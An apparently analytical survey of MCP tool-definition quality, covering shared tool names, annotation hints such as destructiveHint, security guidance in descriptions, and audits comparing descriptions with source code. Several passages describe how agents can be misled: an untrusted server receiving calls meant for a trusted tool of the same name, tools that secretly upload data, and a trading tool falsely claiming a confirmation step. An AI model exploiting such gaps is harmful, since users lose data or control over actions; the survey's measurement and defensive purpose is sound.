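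Repeated tool names are the most common smell in the survey, and also the one that depends most on circumstances. Wang and colleagues describe a repeated name as one that several tools share or nearly share, and give `read_file` and `get_data` as typical examples, but they don't specify the matching rule. Most of the repeats must be between tools on different servers, since names have to be unique within a server.

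Of the two examples, `read_file` is a good name, and its popularity probably helps, because models will have been trained on many functions with that name. A more distinctive name might be less clear. `get_data` would be a poor name even if only one server used it.

A shared tool name causes trouble only when one agent connects to two servers that use it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies name collisions as MCP errors that arise only after a host merges the tool lists of several servers. For example, if a user installs two servers that each offer `send_email`, one for work and one for private mail, and each description reads only "Sends an email", the agent has to guess which account to use.

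Good descriptions don't help if the host calls the wrong tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports this fault in Cursor, a coding assistant. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. This happened even though Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name to keep the tools separate. The list followed the order of the user's configuration file, so the order in which a user installed two servers could make Cursor send messages from the wrong account.

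An attacker can also duplicate a tool's name on purpose. In an example from *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, a trusted server and an untrusted server both offer a tool called `delete_file`, and a carelessly designed host sends the model's call for the trusted tool to the untrusted server.

The 73% doesn't measure how often any of this happens, since that depends on which servers people install together. It may also include copies, because developers often publish modified versions of each other's servers. Each copy repeats the original's tool names, so those names weren't chosen independently.

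*Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) shows how much such choices matter, with three figures on shared names in the same collection of plugins for AI agents. Plugins are bundles of add-ons, and many contain skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. The study found 94,837 distinct skill names, 28% of which appeared in more than one plugin. Because those names were used so often, 78% of individual skills had a name that another plugin also used. When other kinds of add-on were included, 81% of plugins shared at least one name with another plugin.

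The same study counts duplicates within one organisation separately. The most duplicated skill name appeared in 1,012 plugins, but these came from only a handful of owners, while 300 different owners had a `code-reviewer`. Only duplication across owners could cause a conflict for users, and it accounted for most of the collisions. It seems likely that independent MCP tool developers also choose the same obvious names, but the 73% figure doesn't distinguish these cases from copies.

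Neither of the two MCP surveys measures whether tools that do the same thing have different names, such as `getUser` on one server and `fetch_user_info` on another. Wang and colleagues considered consistent terminology as a standard but dropped it because most descriptions are too short for the terms to vary much. In their later experiments on tool choice, they replaced every name with a random identifier, so the results can't show whether repeated names do harm.

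### Where the two surveys agree

Both surveys found that descriptions often leave a tool's purpose unclear. Hasan and colleagues found this in 56% of tools, and Wang and colleagues found 3,572 confusing functional descriptions, which is about a third of their servers. Both surveys also found that many descriptions don't explain when an agent should call the tool. These two findings are the best supported, because two groups reached them with different samples, models and definitions.

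The figures for limits and parameters are much further apart. Unstated limitations affect 89.8% of tools in one survey, while unclear boundaries affect 10.5% of servers in the other. Unexplained parameters affect 84.3% of tools and 11.9% of servers. One would expect the server figures to be higher, since a server with eight tools has eight chances to contain a fault.

The difference probably comes from how the models did the grading. Hasan and colleagues had every component scored for every tool, so a missing component always lowered a score. Wang and colleagues built their categories from problems that a model listed freely, and a model asked for problems is more likely to report a wrong statement than a missing caveat. They also extracted the explanations in the schema, and if they counted these, the gap for parameters would narrow further. Neither survey gives enough detail to test this.

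The two standards create opposite incentives on length. Hasan and colleagues give full marks only to descriptions of four or more sentences and do not penalize excess. Their example of a good description, for a tool called Sequential Thinking, has four bulleted or numbered lists, including nine parameters and ten instructions to the model. Wang and colleagues treat irrelevant detail as a smell because it takes up space in the model's context. A few informative sentences could satisfy both standards, but adding text just to raise a score on one may lower it on the other.

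Two of the smaller figures are the most relevant for judging risk. Wang and colleagues counted 773 cases of missing side effects and 931 of undeclared behaviour, where the code does something that the description omits. They don't explain how the two categories differ, and some servers may be in both. If the counts refer to servers, between 931 and 1,704 servers have at least one of these problems, or roughly 9% to 16% of the collection.

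That range could be too high, because GPT-4o mini may have flagged trivial effects such as writing to a log, or too low, because it may have missed a serious effect buried in a long function. The snapshot is also from March 2025, the month MCP gained annotations, so most of these authors did not yet have a standard place to mark a tool as destructive.

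## Counts of missing fields, parameter explanations and safety hints

By the summer of 2026, server authors had been able to mark a tool as destructive for more than a year. A program can count how many did so, and how many left a description or parameter explanation blank. These counts are easier to repeat than a model's grades of the writing, but they still vary widely, with annotations on about 18% of tools in one collection and 74% in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their tools.

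### A random draw from the official registry

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines servers drawn at random, whereas most surveys cover servers that someone has already selected, usually because they are popular or known to work. The official MCP registry, a public list, held 24,135 servers in August 2026. Afsar kept the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and drew 400 of them. A test program started each server once and requested its tool list. Afsar supplied no passwords or keys, repaired nothing and recorded an outcome for every server.

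| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to complete the opening exchange | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

In Afsar's sample, servers that never started were almost three times as common as servers that needed a login. Some of the 150 that never started might have worked on a second attempt, and a server that crashes because its key is missing could look much like a broken one. Other researchers who lose servers from a sample usually blame missing credentials. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, for example, names authorization as the most obvious limitation of its survey.

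The broken servers matter little, because an agent couldn't use their tools either. But without the 53 locked servers, the sample probably contains too few of the tools that could do real damage, like the API catalogues that left out anything needing a key. The sample is also random only among local npm servers, which made up 30.7% of all registry entries in August, down from 35.1% in July. Remote servers were growing much faster.

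The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and all but seven had a description. By contrast, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from source code and dropped about a fifth of them, which had a missing or unreadable description or no function signature (the line of code that lists a function's inputs). That study read the code without running it, so it could have missed descriptions that servers put together when they start. Afsar's program received the text as a host would. Extraction errors may therefore explain most of the dropped tools, though servers that no longer start could also have worse documentation.

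None of the 2,766 tools had a fatal error in its input schema. A fatal error here means that the schema is absent, gives an invalid type, or has a malformed list of parameters or required fields. `sync_contacts` would pass this test easily, because its schema correctly declares `mode` as a required string. The result shows that software can read these definitions, which is unsurprising if kits generate most schemas from the types in the code. It gives no information about whether a model can understand them. (Nor does a count of zero in 195 servers prove that errors never occur. As many as 1.5% of similar servers could have one, and a sample of this size might still miss them all.)

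### Servers that annotate every tool or none

Annotations were much less common than descriptions, and 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) had none. On 72 servers every tool was annotated, and on the other 122 none were. Server authors presumably make this choice once for a whole server or use a template that sets it. An earlier, unpublished run of the study found four partly annotated servers among 214, and Afsar reports the discrepancy without explaining it.

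A missing annotation on one of these servers therefore doesn't help an agent tell how that tool differs from the others. If a server offers `list_notes` and `delete_all_notes` and annotates neither, it is because the author didn't annotate any of the server's tools.

The pattern also makes the 58.8% less certain than one would expect from 2,766 tools. One server offered 300 tools, about 11% of the total, so the rate would have moved by about 11 points if its author had made the opposite choice. The share of servers without annotations is a steadier measure, at 63% with a margin of error of roughly seven points.

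When connecting to a host, all but one of the 195 servers agreed on a protocol version that already included annotations. Their developers could have used the field, so old software doesn't explain why annotations are missing.

Afsar also ran the test program on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of official reference servers and popular community ones. Sixteen (66.7%) started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make public servers look healthier than they are. This seems right for the starting rate, since people rarely pick a server that doesn't run. The gap in annotations is also plausible, because the people who write reference servers know the specification well. But that gap is based on only 16 servers and about 200 tools, and when servers annotate all their tools or none, a couple of large servers could account for most of the 17-point difference.

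### How benchmark tools differ from published ones

Benchmarks are an extreme case of hand-picking. Tang and colleagues list the sizes of several that use real MCP servers: MCP-Universe has 133 tools on 11 servers, MCP-Atlas has 220 on 36, and LiveMCPBench has 527 on 70. Hasan and colleagues took their 856 tools from collections of this kind. A few dozen servers can't cover the range of published tools. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 of these by function and found that 85% serve fields other than software development, such as finance, media and healthcare.

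Afsar compared the wording of the tools in the random draw with two function-calling benchmarks, BFCL (the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard) and UltraTool. Afsar first looked for records with exactly the same name and description, removed these repeats, and then looked for near-duplicates by comparing the words and word pairs in each record, with more weight on rare ones. Two records counted as near-duplicates if their similarity score was at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

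| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates | Near-duplicates across servers or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The exact repeats are mostly harmless, because a benchmark can reasonably use one tool in many tasks, but they distort any count of documentation faults. Someone who searched the raw BFCL files for tools with missing explanations would count a single incomplete definition once for every task that uses it.

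BFCL's many near-duplicates are not typical of benchmarks in general, since UltraTool has fewer than the real servers do. In the random draw, every near-duplicate was on the same server as the tool it resembled, usually in a family such as `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`. A model choosing between these tools has little more than the verb to distinguish them.

The 0.0% across servers is good evidence against a registry made up mostly of copies, but Afsar's sample could have missed a moderate amount of copying. Afsar drew 400 of 7,258 servers, so if a sampled server had a near-copy elsewhere, the copy had only about a one in 18 chance of also being drawn. Even if one server in ten had such a copy, the draw would contain only about one complete pair on average, and Afsar could compare the two only if both servers started. For the benchmark figures, Afsar used every tool definition listed in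 BFCL's task files and in the English part of UltraTool rather than a random sample, so near-copies there were far more likely to appear together.

The measure also compares words and ignores meaning. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools on different servers that send email through Gmail, under names such as `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. The measure would count these as distinct tools if their descriptions differed, although they do the same job. Conversely, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined data on 367,174 tools and found 169 records named `send_email` with 78 different sets of parameters. The recipient parameter might be `to` in one tool and `recipient_id`, which suggests an account number, in another. A model that has seen many `send_email` tools still needs each new tool's explanation to fill in its parameters correctly.

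### A census of remote servers

Afsar's sample did not include remote servers, which an agent reaches over the internet. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) covers them in a census of the same registry on 27 July 2026. Of 18,688 distinct servers, 9,234 gave a remote address. The researchers asked each of these for its tool list without logging in, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, with 98,291 tools in total. Almost all the others failed to connect.

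None of the servers that responded refused the request for lack of a login. The researchers did not sort the failed connections by cause, so some of those may have been login refusals. Many remote servers evidently publish their tool lists to anyone, even if calling a tool requires an account. The census may therefore include more of the email and payment tools that Afsar's sample probably missed.

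Annotations were far more common here, with 74.0% of tools having a value for at least one of the four hints and 61.7% for all four.

Trofimov and Novikov recorded an explicit "false" separately from an omitted hint. The distinction matters because `readOnlyHint` defaults to false and `destructiveHint` defaults to true, so an explicit "false" repeats the first default but reverses the second. A survey that counted only "true" values would group tools declared non-destructive with tools that left the field blank, though a careful host should treat them in opposite ways.

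#### Values without information

A hint can have a value and still be useless. `destructiveHint` is the clearest case, because it means nothing on a read-only tool. Trofimov and Novikov's figures for all 98,291 tools divide up as follows:

| State of `destructiveHint` | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Has a value, but the tool is marked read-only | 52.8% |
| False, on a tool not marked read-only | about 10% |
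| True, on a tool not marked read-only | 3.1% |
| Omitted | 34.2% |

So 65.8% of tools have a value for this hint, but it adds information for only 12.9%. The redundant values aren't wrong, and the read-only mark is useful by itself if it is accurate. But most tools can have the field filled in while the values give very little information about which tools are destructive.

Only 3.1% of tools declare that they may be destructive. A host that followed the defaults would also have to treat every unmarked tool as potentially destructive, bringing the total to between 29% and 37% of tools, about ten times the share that declare it. The total is a range because some tools that omit `destructiveHint` may be marked read-only.

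Neglect may not explain all of these omissions. Model Context Protocol guidance is to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive tools as non-destructive, and closed-domain tools as closed, since the defaults would otherwise overstate their risk. A tool author who followed this guidance would leave `destructiveHint` blank on a tool that deletes files, because the default is already right. An author who never thought about annotations would also leave it blank, so readers can't tell from the definition whether the omission was deliberate.

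Completed fields are ambiguous too. Trofimov and Novikov suspect that many values come from a kit's defaults or a server template, so no one may have considered the particular tool. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools. Many of these tools may well be searches or lookups, which the combination would suit, but the values could also come from a template.

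Among annotated servers with several tools, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints, which is some evidence against mass pasting. But the distinctions between tools are rough, since the most common combination covers 79% of the tools on a typical annotated server.

The rates count every tool equally, so a publisher with thousands of tools affects them far more than one with five. Overall, 74% of tools have at least one hint. As a hypothetical example, if a single publisher's template had produced every tool with the most common combination, the share among all other publishers' tools would be 57%.

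Tool definitions have no field for some of the information an agent needs. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before it learns whether the payment went through. If `idempotentHint` is true and accurate, the host can infer that retrying the payment is safe. But none of the four hints covers how to check the first payment or whether the agent can reverse it, so the agent has to guess or ask even when all four are filled in.

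### Security guidance in 1,856 tool definitions

Annotations describe a tool's risks only as true or false, so anything more specific has to be in the text. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such detail in 100 servers. To choose them, they searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by popularity and screened them by hand. They then connected to each server and collected 1,856 tool definitions in total. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 325 (17.5%) had annotations, and 234 described the format of their output.

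The researchers then sorted the text into four levels. They counted all of a tool's parameter descriptions as one entry, so both columns add up to 1,856.

| Level | What the text contains | Tool descriptions | Parameter descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, or nothing informative | 1 (0.05%) | 180 (9.70%) |
| T1 | Only the basic function | 1,210 (65.19%) | 209 (11.26%) |
| T2 | Constraints, such as input requirements or scope of use | 515 (27.75%) | 1,433 (77.21%) |
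| T3 | Security restrictions, advice against misuse or limits on access | 130 (7.00%) | 34 (1.83%) |

The tool `webpage-to-markdown`, an example from Shi and colleagues, shows what the lower levels leave out. Its description is "Convert a webpage to markdown", and its one parameter, `url`, is described as "URL of the webpage to convert". Both are clear, but neither mentions that the server originally checked only that the caller had supplied a URL. An outsider could therefore use the server to fetch pages from the private network it ran on, which they could not normally reach. A T3 description would have told the model to refuse such addresses.

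Security guidance is rare even among the tools that most need it. Shi and colleagues found that about a third of the tools access the web, databases or files, or run commands in a terminal. Even if every T3 text, in a tool description or a parameter description, belonged to a different one of these tools, nearly three quarters of them would have no security guidance.

The T3 descriptions are also long, averaging more than nine sentences, while a T1 description is usually a single sentence. Authors who write about security seem to write a lot about everything. Similarly, tools in Hasan and colleagues' survey that did well on one component tended to do well on others.

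The scale does not measure whether a description mentions the tool's side effects. A warning that `sync_contacts` may empty an online address book would be very useful to a careful agent, but it could count as either a constraint or security guidance. A description could also reach T3 by stating an access rule without mentioning the deletions. The figures of 7.00% and 1.83% are best read as the share of descriptions that show some explicit thought about misuse.

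### Parameters with no description

Shi and colleagues' count of T0 entries is also the best large count of missing parameter descriptions. Of 1,856 tools, 180 (9.70%) had no informative parameter descriptions. This is close to the 11.9% that follows from Wang and colleagues' count, although the units differ, and far below the 84.3% of tools with "opaque" parameters in Hasan and colleagues' survey.

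That last difference is partly due to where parameters are explained. Constraints on use appear in 28% of tool descriptions but 77% of parameter descriptions, so tool developers mostly explain parameters in the input schema, and Hasan and colleagues' grading instructions gave no credit for explanations there. A model that receives the whole definition is therefore much better informed than the 84.3% figure implies.

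SpiderRating's *98% of MCP Tools Don't Tell AI Agents When to Use Them* reports that only 3% of 78,849 tool descriptions document the format of their parameters, an even worse figure from a larger collection. It appears to count the free text as well, so it has the same problem, and SpiderRating is a rating service with an interest in finding faults.

The 9.70% could still be too low, because Shi and colleagues combined all of a tool's parameter descriptions, so a tool with one explained parameter and nine blank ones would not count as empty. It could also be too high, because some of the 180 tools may take no parameters and so have nothing to explain.

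*I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers* (Li, 2026) is a small check by a practitioner, who wrote a lint program to test definitions against fixed rules and ran it on servers for well-known services. The server for Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, had 132 parameters without a description. Todoist's had 110, and those for MongoDB and Airtable had 66 each. Firecrawl offered 26 tools, so an average tool had about five unexplained parameters. These included `url`, which a model can probably understand without a description, and `jsonOptions`, which is much harder to understand.

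Li traces nearly all the missing descriptions to schemas that developers generated from Zod or OpenAPI definitions without adding explanations. Fixing this mostly requires someone to write them. An archived, unmaintained Slack server scored 97 because its author had documented every parameter by hand. The maintainers of another server, Context7, filled in all their missing descriptions while Li was writing the article.

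Li also gave a small model tasks that a server's tools could not do. On small, well-documented servers the model always declined, but with Firecrawl's tools it called one anyway half the time. Blank parameter descriptions may be the cause, but Firecrawl also has many tools with similar names, and the test can't separate the two effects. Li chose the servers, the rules and the program, so the scan is better evidence of how blanks arise than of how common they are.

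### Why annotation coverage differs so much

The annotation counts come from four samples. For every sample, the table shows the share of tools that have annotations. Afsar reports the share without them, so the table subtracts those figures from 100%.

| Source | Population | Date | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Popular servers on GitHub | Early 2026 (approximate) | 1,856 tools on 100 servers | 17.5% |
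| Afsar, random draw | Local npm servers in the official registry | August 2026 | 2,766 tools on 195 servers | 41.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked | Reference and popular servers | 2026, before the random draw | About 200 tools on 16 servers | 58.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote servers in the official registry | 27 July 2026 | 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers | 74.0% |

The figures differ partly because the definitions differ slightly. Trofimov and Novikov looked for at least one of the four hints, while Shi and colleagues counted the annotations block, which might hold only a display title. Requiring a hint would lower Shi and colleagues' figure further, so the difference in definition can't explain why their figure is the lowest.

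Timing may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues searched for known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and probably collected their servers at about the same time, when annotations were less than a year old. Developers may have added many since. But Afsar's sample and the census of remote servers were taken from the same registry within a month of each other, and their results still differ by 33 points.

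That gap is more likely to reflect who runs the servers. An organisation that hosts public servers has to keep them working and may build dozens from one template, so one decision to include annotations can cover thousands of tools. A local package may be one person's side project. The studies don't test this explanation, and large publishers' weight in the census could produce a similar gap even if remote and local servers don't generally differ.

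A server's popularity is a poor guide to how well it is documented. Afsar's hand-picked servers have better coverage than the random draw, but Shi and colleagues' popular servers have much worse coverage. A sample of well-known servers can therefore overstate or understate typical coverage, depending on whether it includes the reference servers and when the researchers collected it.

These averages are of little help to someone about to install a particular server. If Afsar's pattern holds, that server has annotations on either all of its tools or none, which the user can check in its tool list. The averages are more useful to people who design hosts, because they show how often a rule based on annotations could be applied.

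They still omit the figure such a designer would most want: coverage among tools that can do damage. Measuring that requires reading the code to identify those tools. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Neither Side Confirms* for a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official registry. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, and that another 20% have only the annotation.

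## Audits that compare descriptions with source code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare tool definitions with source code on 2,214 servers, and reports that 9.93% of the tools don't match their code. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who looked for security guidance in tool definitions.) The team's hand checks suggest that the true share is somewhat higher. The most common fault is a description that covers more than the tool can do. Hidden side effects are the main problem in only a quarter of these mismatches.

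### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool T as a pair: D is the information the model sees, and C is the code. They call D the "tool description", but it includes the name and input schema as well as the free text, so it is the tool definition without its annotations. They compare D and C on the tool's function, written Φ, and on its effects on its environment, written Ψ. Their definition of description-code inconsistency (DCI) is:

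```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

A tool is inconsistent if its described function differs from its actual function, or if running it has any effect that the description doesn't disclose. The function has to match exactly, so a description fails if it covers too much or too little. For effects, only omissions count, so a warning about a deletion that never happens would pass. This makes sense for safety, because an unnecessary warning makes an agent slightly too cautious, while a missing one could lead it to delete a user's address book.

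The definition covers seven subtypes, which the researchers illustrate with variations on one file-search tool.

| Group | Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
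| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared side effects | Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| Undeclared side effects | State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, then searches |
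| Undeclared side effects | Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

The groups don't rank mismatches by severity. The most harmful tool in the table is probably the one that deletes a file, and it is in the functionality group. The groups also overlap, since a tool that makes an undeclared search of cloud storage also sends the query off the machine. Resource overconsumption depends on a cost threshold, but the researchers don't give its value, so in practice the model that does the checking determines how much is too much.

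Because D leaves out annotations, a tool whose only warning is a destructive hint would count as having an undeclared side effect. This probably affects few tools here, as most of the code dates from 2025, when annotations were new.

### One question asked in two ways

The researchers' detector, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. It scans a server's source code for four common ways of registering a tool in Python, and recovers each tool's name, schema, text and entry function (the function that runs when a model calls the tool).
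2. It follows calls from the entry function to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, with their arguments where the code fixes them.
3. It gives the definition and the collected code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two separate prompts. One asks whether the pair is consistent, and the other asks whether it is inconsistent. Each answer includes a label and a reason.
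4. If the two labels agree, the label stands. If they differ, even just on the subtype, a third prompt shows the model both reasons and asks it to decide, with an instruction to disregard trivial differences.

The two prompts are there because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. Shi and colleagues measured this tendency on 400 tools that they had labelled by hand, 197 of them inconsistent. They report percentages, which convert to these counts:

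| Method | Tools flagged | Correctly flagged | Inconsistent tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency prompt only | 97 | 93 | 104 |
| Inconsistency prompt only | 250 | 197 | 0 |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 5 |

The model needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools. Based on the counts, its final decision must have matched the inconsistency prompt's result for 103 of these. So the same model had accepted about half of the 200 flagged tools when the question was put the other way.

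If the proportions in this sample held for the whole survey, the consistency prompt alone would have flagged about 5% of the tools that have a description, and the inconsistency prompt alone about 33%. The hand labels support the headline figure, which lies between the two. A similar survey with one prompt and no hand labels could have published either of those extremes, and readers could not have told that it was too low or too high.

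The researchers also tested the detector on 280 inconsistent tools that they made by altering consistent ones, 40 for each subtype. It found 263. Of the 17 it missed, 14 had ambiguous descriptions, presumably because there is no fixed point at which a description becomes too vague.

### Results for 19,200 tools

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools extracted | 19,200, on 2,214 Python servers |
| Tools with a description | 17,030 (88.70%) |
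| Tools flagged as inconsistent | 1,907 (9.93% of all tools, 11.20% of those with a description) |
| Servers with at least one flagged tool | 775 (35.00%) |
| Cases that are mainly mismatched functionality | 75.2% |
| Cases that are mainly undeclared side effects | 24.8% |

The 11.20% is the more useful of the two rates, because the detector could check only tools with a description.

Overclaimed functionality is the largest subtype, at 35.40% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many tool authors describe features they intend to build. An agent that relies on such a description will usually just fail at its task, and the failure will be visible.

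The 24.8% corresponds to about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description. The researchers counted each case once, under its primary subtype, so this is a minimum for undeclared side effects among the flagged tools. They print eight real cases in detail. Six involve an undeclared side effect, and five of those six also have a functionality label. Some of the cases in the other 75.2% must therefore have undeclared side effects too, though the number is unknown. On these figures, between 2.8% and 11.2% of the tools with a description were flagged by the detector and have an undeclared side effect.

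Many of these effects may be minor. The researchers' opening example is a weather tool that saves the city a user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Most people would want to know that the tool reports their queries, but few would call that dangerous. The survey doesn't grade effects by severity.

The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools make up 8.27% of all servers but hold 60.30% of the cases. Another 427 servers have only one flagged tool each. This concentration may be partly because large servers have more chances to accumulate faults, but the researchers also point to habits and code templates that one author uses for every tool.

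They support this explanation with the finding that, on servers with several flagged tools, 66% of the cases belong to their server's most common subtype. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a server with two flagged tools of different subtypes automatically scores 50%, since one of the two still counts as the most common.

### Three mismatches and their consequences

One tool submits orders to MAX, a trading exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code sends the order without any such prompt. The author may have been thinking of the host's approval dialog, which the server's code can't display. But hosts differ in when they show this dialog, so an agent that relies on the sentence could place a trade that the user has no chance to stop.

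Another tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that reads text from images), but its code uploads the file to an external service. Shi and colleagues take the description to mean that the conversion happens on the user's machine, although "local" could refer only to the file. Either way, the description does not mention the upload. An agent converting a confidential contract might choose this tool to keep the contract off the internet.

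The third looks like a copying mistake. The tool is described as forecasting weather by city or district, but its code looks up exchange rates. An agent would soon notice, because the result would be about the wrong subject.

The researchers use these and the other printed cases to derive five kinds of consequence: failed tasks, unexpected operations, hidden load on the system, harm to privacy, and openings for malicious authors. They reached this list by reading code, not by running the tools against live systems. They also did not test whether an agent would choose the tools or notice a problem. The survey therefore measures how common the mismatches are, but not how often they do harm.

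In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did run agents, but with skills (packaged instructions, often with scripts) rather than MCP tools. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills and built 49 tasks, each based on one inconsistency. Three models attempted the tasks with the original skill and with a version in which the researchers had fixed the inconsistency.

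| Model | Gain in average score after the repair | Runs in which the model followed the fault into failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.136 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.085 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.023 | 12% |

The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the models differed mainly in how they handled the fault. DeepSeek's model recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered a fault. Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies is a poor measure of the risk.

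This seems right for the faults they studied, but it is less reassuring about undeclared side effects. They mostly kept cases in which the documentation overclaims or contradicts the code, and by default they excluded undocumented behaviour as typically benign. An agent can often detect an overclaim because the promised result doesn't arrive. A hidden upload doesn't change the expected result, so the agent sees no failure to recover from. An agent can also open a skill's files, including its scripts, but it normally has no access to an MCP tool's code.

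### Correcting the rate for the detector's errors

To check the detector, Shi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Two of the researchers examined each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed inconsistencies among the others.

From this they report a recall of 97.46% (192 of 197), where recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the detector finds. This figure is correct for the 400 sampled tools but not for the whole survey, because flagged tools make up half of the sample but only 11% of the surveyed tools with a description. Each unflagged tool in the sample represents about 76 tools in the survey, while each flagged one represents fewer than ten, so the five inconsistencies the detector missed need much more weight.

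| Detector's verdict | Tools in the survey | Errors in 200 checked | Estimated real inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 8 false alarms (4.0%) | 1,907 × 0.960 ≈ 1,831 |
| Not flagged | 15,123 | 5 misses (2.5%) | 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

On this estimate, about 13% of tools with a description are inconsistent (2,209 of 17,030), compared with the 11.20% that the detector flagged. The detector's recall is about 83% (1,831 of 2,209), so it misses roughly one inconsistent tool in six. Its precision, the share of flagged tools that really are inconsistent, stays at 96% because it depends only on the flagged tools.

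Five is a small number to base this on. With 5 misses in 200, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 0.8% to 5.7%. If the rate for flagged tools stays fixed, the total varies as follows:

| Share of unflagged tools that are really inconsistent | Missed tools | Prevalence among described tools | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 125 | 11.5% | 94% |
| 2.5% (observed) | about 378 | 13.0% | 83% |
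| 5.7% | about 870 | 15.8% | 68% |

Prevalence is fairly well established, at between 11% and 16%, but recall is not. Even in the most favourable case, recall is below the published 97.46%.

The correction assumes that both groups of 200 were simple random samples from the full survey and that the human labels are right. The second assumption is weaker. The researchers say the two examiners validated the pairs but don't mention hiding the detector's verdict from them. An examiner who could see that the detector had marked a tool "consistent" might look less hard for a problem, so the true number of misses could be higher. The examiners also worked from source code, so both they and the detector missed any effect that the code doesn't reveal.

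The 35% figure for servers also needs correcting, but the published data are insufficient for that. Some of the estimated 378 missed tools must be on servers where the detector flagged nothing, and counting those servers would raise the figure. Excluding servers whose only flagged tool was a false alarm would lower it. Misses outnumber false alarms by about five to one, so the true share is probably above 35%.

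### Tools with no description at all

The survey found no description for 2,170 tools, or 11.30% of the total. In Afsar's random draw from the official registry, only 7 of 2,766 tools (about 0.25%) lacked one. The two samples differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

One difference between the two audits is the programming language. Afsar tested JavaScript packages, whose developers typically write the description as a separate item when registering a tool. Shi and colleagues studied only Python servers, and they suggest that some developers left out the docstring without realising that the Python kit would use it as the description.

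The samples are also about a year apart. Shi and colleagues reused servers that *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had gathered from six online markets in a 14-day crawl. Afsar's sample is from August 2026, when tool authors had more examples and advice to follow.

Afsar asked running servers for their tools, while Shi and colleagues read source code, as Tang and colleagues did in their survey. This method can miss text that a server assembles when it starts, and it includes unfinished projects that may never have run.

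Nobody has separated these causes. Afsar's figure is the better guide to what an agent will find on a working JavaScript server. No equally good figure exists for Python.

The 2,170 tools with no description also affect the headline rate of 9.93%, which includes them in its denominator but counts none of them as inconsistent. One could equally call these tools ambiguous, and then 21% of all the tools would fail.

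### MCPDiFF and the README

An earlier survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Don't believe everything you read*, covered more servers (10,240) and reached a similar-sounding figure by a very different method. It used a program the team built, called MCPDiFF, which maps the calls between functions in a server's code. Starting from the functions that no other function calls, the program has a language model summarise what each chain of calls does. The model also summarises the functions that the server's documentation describes. The program then converts both sets of summaries into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how much of the code's functionality has a close match in the documentation.

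| Match level | Share of the code's functions that the documentation covers | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
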